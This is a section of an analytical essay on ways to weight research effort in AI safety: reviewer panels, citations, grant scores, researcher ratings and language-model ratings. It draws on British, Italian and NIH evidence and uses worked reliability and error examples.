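The specialists would be the main expense. The Unjournal comparison covered 45 papers, and the 95% range around its main correlation was 0.26 to 0.70. With 200 works and the same correlation, the range would shrink to about 0.41 to 0.61. If three specialists from each of two camps spent two hours on each of the 200 works, they would need 2,400 hours, or about $290,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for experts. An organiser could reduce this cost by giving each specialist only a sample of the works, as long as enough works have raters from both camps.

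## Whether the methods agree and which errors matter

Nobody has run a trial comparing these methods on AI safety research, so the best evidence on whether they agree comes from other fields. Studies of British and Italian universities, American medical research and machine learning have compared two measures of the same work. The measures usually agree weakly on single papers or grants and much better on large groups. That helps a donor who needs to estimate a field's total effort, unless both measures are wrong in the same way.

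### Reviewers and citations in Britain

The star ratings used to test language models come from Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which guides about £2 billion a year of university research funding. At least two members of an expert panel assess each submitted work. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) cites an estimated cost of £246 million for the 2014 exercise, mostly for the time universities spent preparing submissions. That is nearly £1,300 for each of about 191,000 works, though the exercise also assessed universities' wider impact and research environment. Officials chose the quality weights for funding as a matter of policy, counting a four-star work four times as much as a three-star one.

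Citation counts would be far cheaper than the panels. In *The Metric Tide*, Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues (2015) reviewed whether citation counts or other indicators could replace the panels. According to Wired-Gov's *Metrics cannot replace peer review in the next REF*, the analysis compared panel scores for 149,670 works with 15 indicators, including citations, downloads and Twitter mentions. Correlations with a four-star rating were generally below 0.5, and nearly all the indicators did worse on recent work. In the physical sciences and engineering, women were less likely to get four stars than men with the same indicators. The comparison cannot show whether the panels underrated the women or the indicators overrated them. Wilsdon and colleagues concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement".

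Traag and Waltman argued that agreement should be tested on departments rather than single works, because the REF funds departments. They compared each department's share of four-star work with its share of papers among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in five disciplines, including 0.86 in physics, whereas *The Metric Tide* had found about 0.2 to 0.4 for single works. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) lists a correlation of 0.91 for psychology departments in an earlier British exercise, in 1996. Department averages agree better than scores for single works because lucky and unlucky papers offset each other.

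Correlations between totals can be misleadingly high. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.39 for departments' shares of top work but 0.96 for their total amounts, because large departments have more of everything. When Traag and Waltman simulated two unrelated measures and multiplied both by department size, the totals still correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. Two methods of estimating effective effort could rank twenty cause areas almost identically just because some areas have a hundred times as many people as others.

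The percentage gap between two totals is a better test of agreement than their correlation. In biology, the totals correlated at 0.98 but typically differed by 32%. In physics, they differed by 12%, about as much as Traag and Waltman's model predicts for two panels reviewing the same work.

*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compares citations with provisional star scores for individual articles from the 2021 exercise, which the organisers later had to delete. Across 87,739 articles, citations and stars were positively correlated in all 34 subject areas, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.57 (in chemistry). But in every subject, at least one of the 25 most cited articles got fewer than four stars, so an analyst looking for a field's few best contributions cannot just take the most cited. The panels' scores were an imperfect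 standard too, since each assessor had about 370 works to score in about a year.

### How far two noisy measures can agree

A weak correlation does not prove that either measure is bad. If two measures have reliabilities ρ<sub>x</sub> and ρ<sub>y</sub> and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r = q\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where *q* is the correlation they would have without any error. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, *r* cannot exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

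If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.25, roughly the figure for conference reviewers, the average of two has a reliability of 0.40. Suppose citations have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that if the same papers could be published in two separate worlds, their citation counts in the two would correlate at 0.6. The average of two reviews could then correlate with citations at no more than 0.49, even if both tracked the same quality. An observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a *q* of 0.61. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) notes that a correlation shows only that two measures have something in common, and they may still measure largely different things.

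The chemistry figure of 0.57 is above the limit in this example. Chemistry reviewers may be more reliable than I assumed for conference reviewers, or their errors may not be independent of the errors in citation counts. Reviewers and citing authors can both be impressed by a famous journal. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models and research evaluation, reports that citations barely correlate with reviewers' judgements once they are measured against the average for the same journal. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from journal reputation. It could also be that good journals select good papers, so comparing papers only within a journal removes real differences in quality. Some reviewers had also seen the citation counts. In 2014, 11 of the 36 REF panels asked for them, and members mostly used them in borderline cases.

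Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, studied 4,560 Italian papers that two reviewers had scored independently. Citations predicted one reviewer's score about as well as the other reviewer's score did, with a typical gap of about 3 points on a scale from 3 to 30. The gaps were generally smaller for universities' average scores. In physics, however, citations did worse at predicting these averages, with a gap of 1.9 points compared with 1.0 between the two sets of reviewers. Journal-level indicators did as well as a paper's own citations, which again fits a shared reliance on reputation. Baccini and De Nicolao have disputed an earlier Italian study that reached a similar conclusion about single papers.

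Averaging scores across a department's papers can hide the fact that reviews and citations both partly reflect reputation. Suppose reviews and citations each correlate at 0.4 with a paper's real worth and at 0.5 with its authors' reputation, and that worth and reputation are unrelated. The two measures then correlate at 0.41 for single papers (0.4² + 0.5²). If departments differ in worth and reputation in the same proportions as papers do, averaging over enough papers brings their correlation close to 1. Each measure's correlation with real worth would reach only 0.62. Traag and Waltman note that without an independent third measure, nobody can tell whether reviewers or citations better reflect quality.

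### Grant scores and later results

Two studies of NIH medical research grants seem to contradict each other. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Among grants in the same field and year, a score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, previous grants and institution. Reviewers had apparently noticed something that these controls did not capture.

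In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 awards with percentile scores of 20 or better, since few weaker applications now win funding. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

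The narrow range of scores may explain this, as it also lowered agreement among reviewers of funded NIH applications. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a screening test for pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The NIH also funds applications within a narrow range of scores. In 2007 and 2008 it funded 17% of new applications, and 97% of the funded applications had scores of 30 or better. If scores and results were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 among all applications would fall to about 0.09 in the top fifth, the correlation that Fang and colleagues found.

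However, the narrower range of scores in Fang and colleagues' study does not explain its contrast with Li and Agha's, because the two studies mostly describe the same weak relationship in different terms. Before adjusting for other factors, Li and Agha found 5.3 more citations for each point of improvement in score. Given how much scores and citations vary in their data, that implies a correlation of about 0.09, as in Fang and colleagues' data. Fang and colleagues' scores were only about half as spread out, but each point went with 9.6 more citations, which offset the narrower spread. At that rate, a 10-point improvement goes with 96 more citations, a third of the average for all the grants. That difference matters to an agency with thousands of grants, but it is little help in predicting the citations of any one grant, because the standard deviation of citations was 574.

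Lindner and Nakamura doubt that such studies can test reviewers fairly. The NIH funded about 15% of the successful applications ahead of others with better scores. It also often negotiated changes before funding a project, so the scores were for earlier versions of the projects. They also reject citations as a measure of scientific impact, partly because scientists tend to cite papers that support their own arguments.

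Conference reviews show a similarly weak relationship. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports that review scores and citations correlated at 0.15 for accepted ICLR papers, and at 0.09 to 0.10 for accepted NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. Because all of these papers were accepted, their scores covered a narrow range.

That excuse does not apply to a comparison of accepted and rejected papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares 8,586 accepted ICLR papers with 13,716 rejected ones on disruptiveness, a measure meant to capture how far a paper changes the direction of later research. The two groups had almost the same average, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the top tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Reviewers may be unable to recognise disruptive work, or the measure may be too noisy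 for anyone to predict. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* found that authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations even among papers with similar review scores, and that the gap between high- and low-ranked papers was larger where the reviews were better.

### Individual errors and group-wide errors

Errors that would mislead a funder choosing between two applicants often cancel in the total that a donor needs. In the earlier example of 100 specialists and 1,000 adjacent researchers with weight 0.2, effective effort is 300. Suppose the analyst misjudges everyone's skill by 50%, too high or too low at random. Each specialist's weight is then wrong by 0.5 and each adjacent researcher's by 0.1, so the standard error of the total is

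$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2 + 1000 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{35} \approx 5.9$$

or 2% of effective effort. If she instead judges every person's skill perfectly but sets the relevance of adjacent work 50% too high, the group's weight becomes 0.3 and effective effort rises to 400, which is 33% too high. The same proportional error does about 17 times as much damage because it goes in the same direction for 1,000 people. With 10,000 adjacent researchers, the random errors would shrink to 0.5% of the total and the relevance error would grow to 48%.

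Random errors cancel less well when they are multiplicative. If an analyst doubles one person's weight and halves that of an equally good colleague, their combined weight rises by 25%. Lognormal errors as large as those in the comparisons that Moss reanalysed (σ = 1) would make the expected total about 65% too high, even with no bias on the logarithmic scale. This inflation does no harm if it affects every group equally, including the specialists who serve as the reference. But raters who know the specialists well and the adjacent researchers poorly will inflate the adjacent group more.

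A few exceptional researchers weaken the cancelling further. If each weight *w* has an independent error of the same proportion δ, the proportional error in the total is δ/√*N*<sub>eff</sub>, where

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

is the number of equally productive people whose errors would cancel to the same extent.

| Weights of 100 specialists | Total | *N*<sub>eff</sub> | Error in total if each weight is off by 50% |
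|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| Ninety at 1, ten at 10 | 190 | 33 | 9% |
| Ninety-nine at 1, one at 100 | 199 | 3.9 | 25% |

In the bottom row, half the total depends on one person, so checking her quality weight matters more than checking everyone else's. But the methods are often poor at identifying the best work, as the NeurIPS committees and the British citation data showed. The NIH results are somewhat encouraging, since grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than those with worse scores. Among the worse scores, Fang and colleagues found no significant differences between neighbouring scores.

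### Four groups and six methods

An invented field shows how much the choice of method can matter. It has 100 specialists at non-profits, 150 safety researchers at AI companies, 50 independent researchers who publish on forums, and 1,000 academics in adjacent fields. The specialists are weighted 1 throughout. The other weights are also invented, but follow tendencies the methods have shown in practice. The last column assumes logarithmic returns.

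| Method | Company | Independent | Academic | Effective effort | Value of one more specialist, relative to headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,300 | 1.0 |
| Analyst's judgement | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 475 | 2.7 |
| Expert panel | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 313 | 4.2 |
| Citations | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Funders' grants | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 170 | 7.6 |
| Researchers' ratings | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 995 | 1.3 |
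| Language model | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1,095 | 1.2 |

The analyst uses Leech's 80% discount for academics, and the panel takes the geometric mean of two camps' weights, 0.2 and 0.02. Citation databases favour company papers and leave out forum posts. The citation-based weight for academics, 0.6, is close to the ratio of average citations per AI article to average citations per AI safety article. Grant records leave out researchers paid by companies. Human raters and language models often use a narrow part of the scale, so treating their scores as ratios makes the academics look nearly as useful as the specialists.

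Across the six methods, effective effort ranges from 170 to 1,095, so the estimated value of one more specialist varies by a factor of 6.4. That is a difference of 1.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, enough to reverse the ranking of two problems with close scores. If returns diminish more slowly, with η = 0.375, the factor falls to 2.0.

Most of the range comes from the weight for academics. If all six methods gave them 0.2, effective effort would range only from 320 to 600, a factor of 1.9. Much of the remaining range comes from the company researchers, who count double under citations and not at all under grants. The sign of their weight could matter too. An analyst who thought company safety work did harm and gave it a weight of −0.5 would reduce her total from 475 to 250.

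Citations, researchers' ratings and the language model give totals within about 10% of one another. They agree because all three mainly measure attention or the quality of papers, and none of them properly discounts the academics for working on something else. Their agreement therefore does not confirm that effective effort is about 1,000.

The analyst could improve the academics' weight without assessing all 1,000 of them. If their true weights average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, accurate judgements of 100 randomly chosen academics would give an average with a standard error of about 0.04. Across all 1,000 academics, that equals 40 specialists, or 8% of her total. But if two camps disagree about which work is relevant, she would need a separate average for each, and a larger sample would not reduce the difference between them.

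### The methods compared

The reliability figures below are for one reviewer or model unless otherwise noted in the table. None of the validity evidence measures how much the research reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

| Method | Cost | Reliability | Validity evidence | Ease of manipulation | Fit to a small, divided field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's judgement | A few hours | Rarely tested; guesses can differ tenfold or more | Only the argument for each number | Easy for the author, but visible if the workings are public | Needs little data, but usually reflects one camp |
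| Expert panel | Hours per item; 20 to 40 hours for nine grants | Fair agreement on order, poor agreement on ratios | Good for measurable quantities; no answer key for research value | Through the choice of experts, briefing or averaging rule | Good if it reports camps separately, but independent experts are scarce |
| Citations | Almost free, plus the work of adding missing papers | Counts are repeatable, but depend on the database and field definition | Correlations of 0.02 to 0.57 with REF scores | Cheap for one person, hard for a whole field | Poor, because it misses forum posts and private work |
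| Funders' evaluations | Free if published, expensive to produce | Often 0.2 to 0.3, and near zero among the best applications | Correlation of about 0.09 with citations among funded NIH grants | Applicants can tailor proposals to a few donors | Useful for unpublished work, but omits most company research |
| Researchers' ratings | Several specialists' time per item | About 0.25 for conference papers | Weak link with citations among accepted papers | Friends can trade high scores and rivals can mark each other down | Well informed, but raters have ties and camps |
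| Language models | Often under $1 per paper | Consistent between runs, less so between models | Ranks papers about as well as a second expert in one small test | Through wording, hidden text or the choice of prompt | Can cover every format, but untested on safety research |
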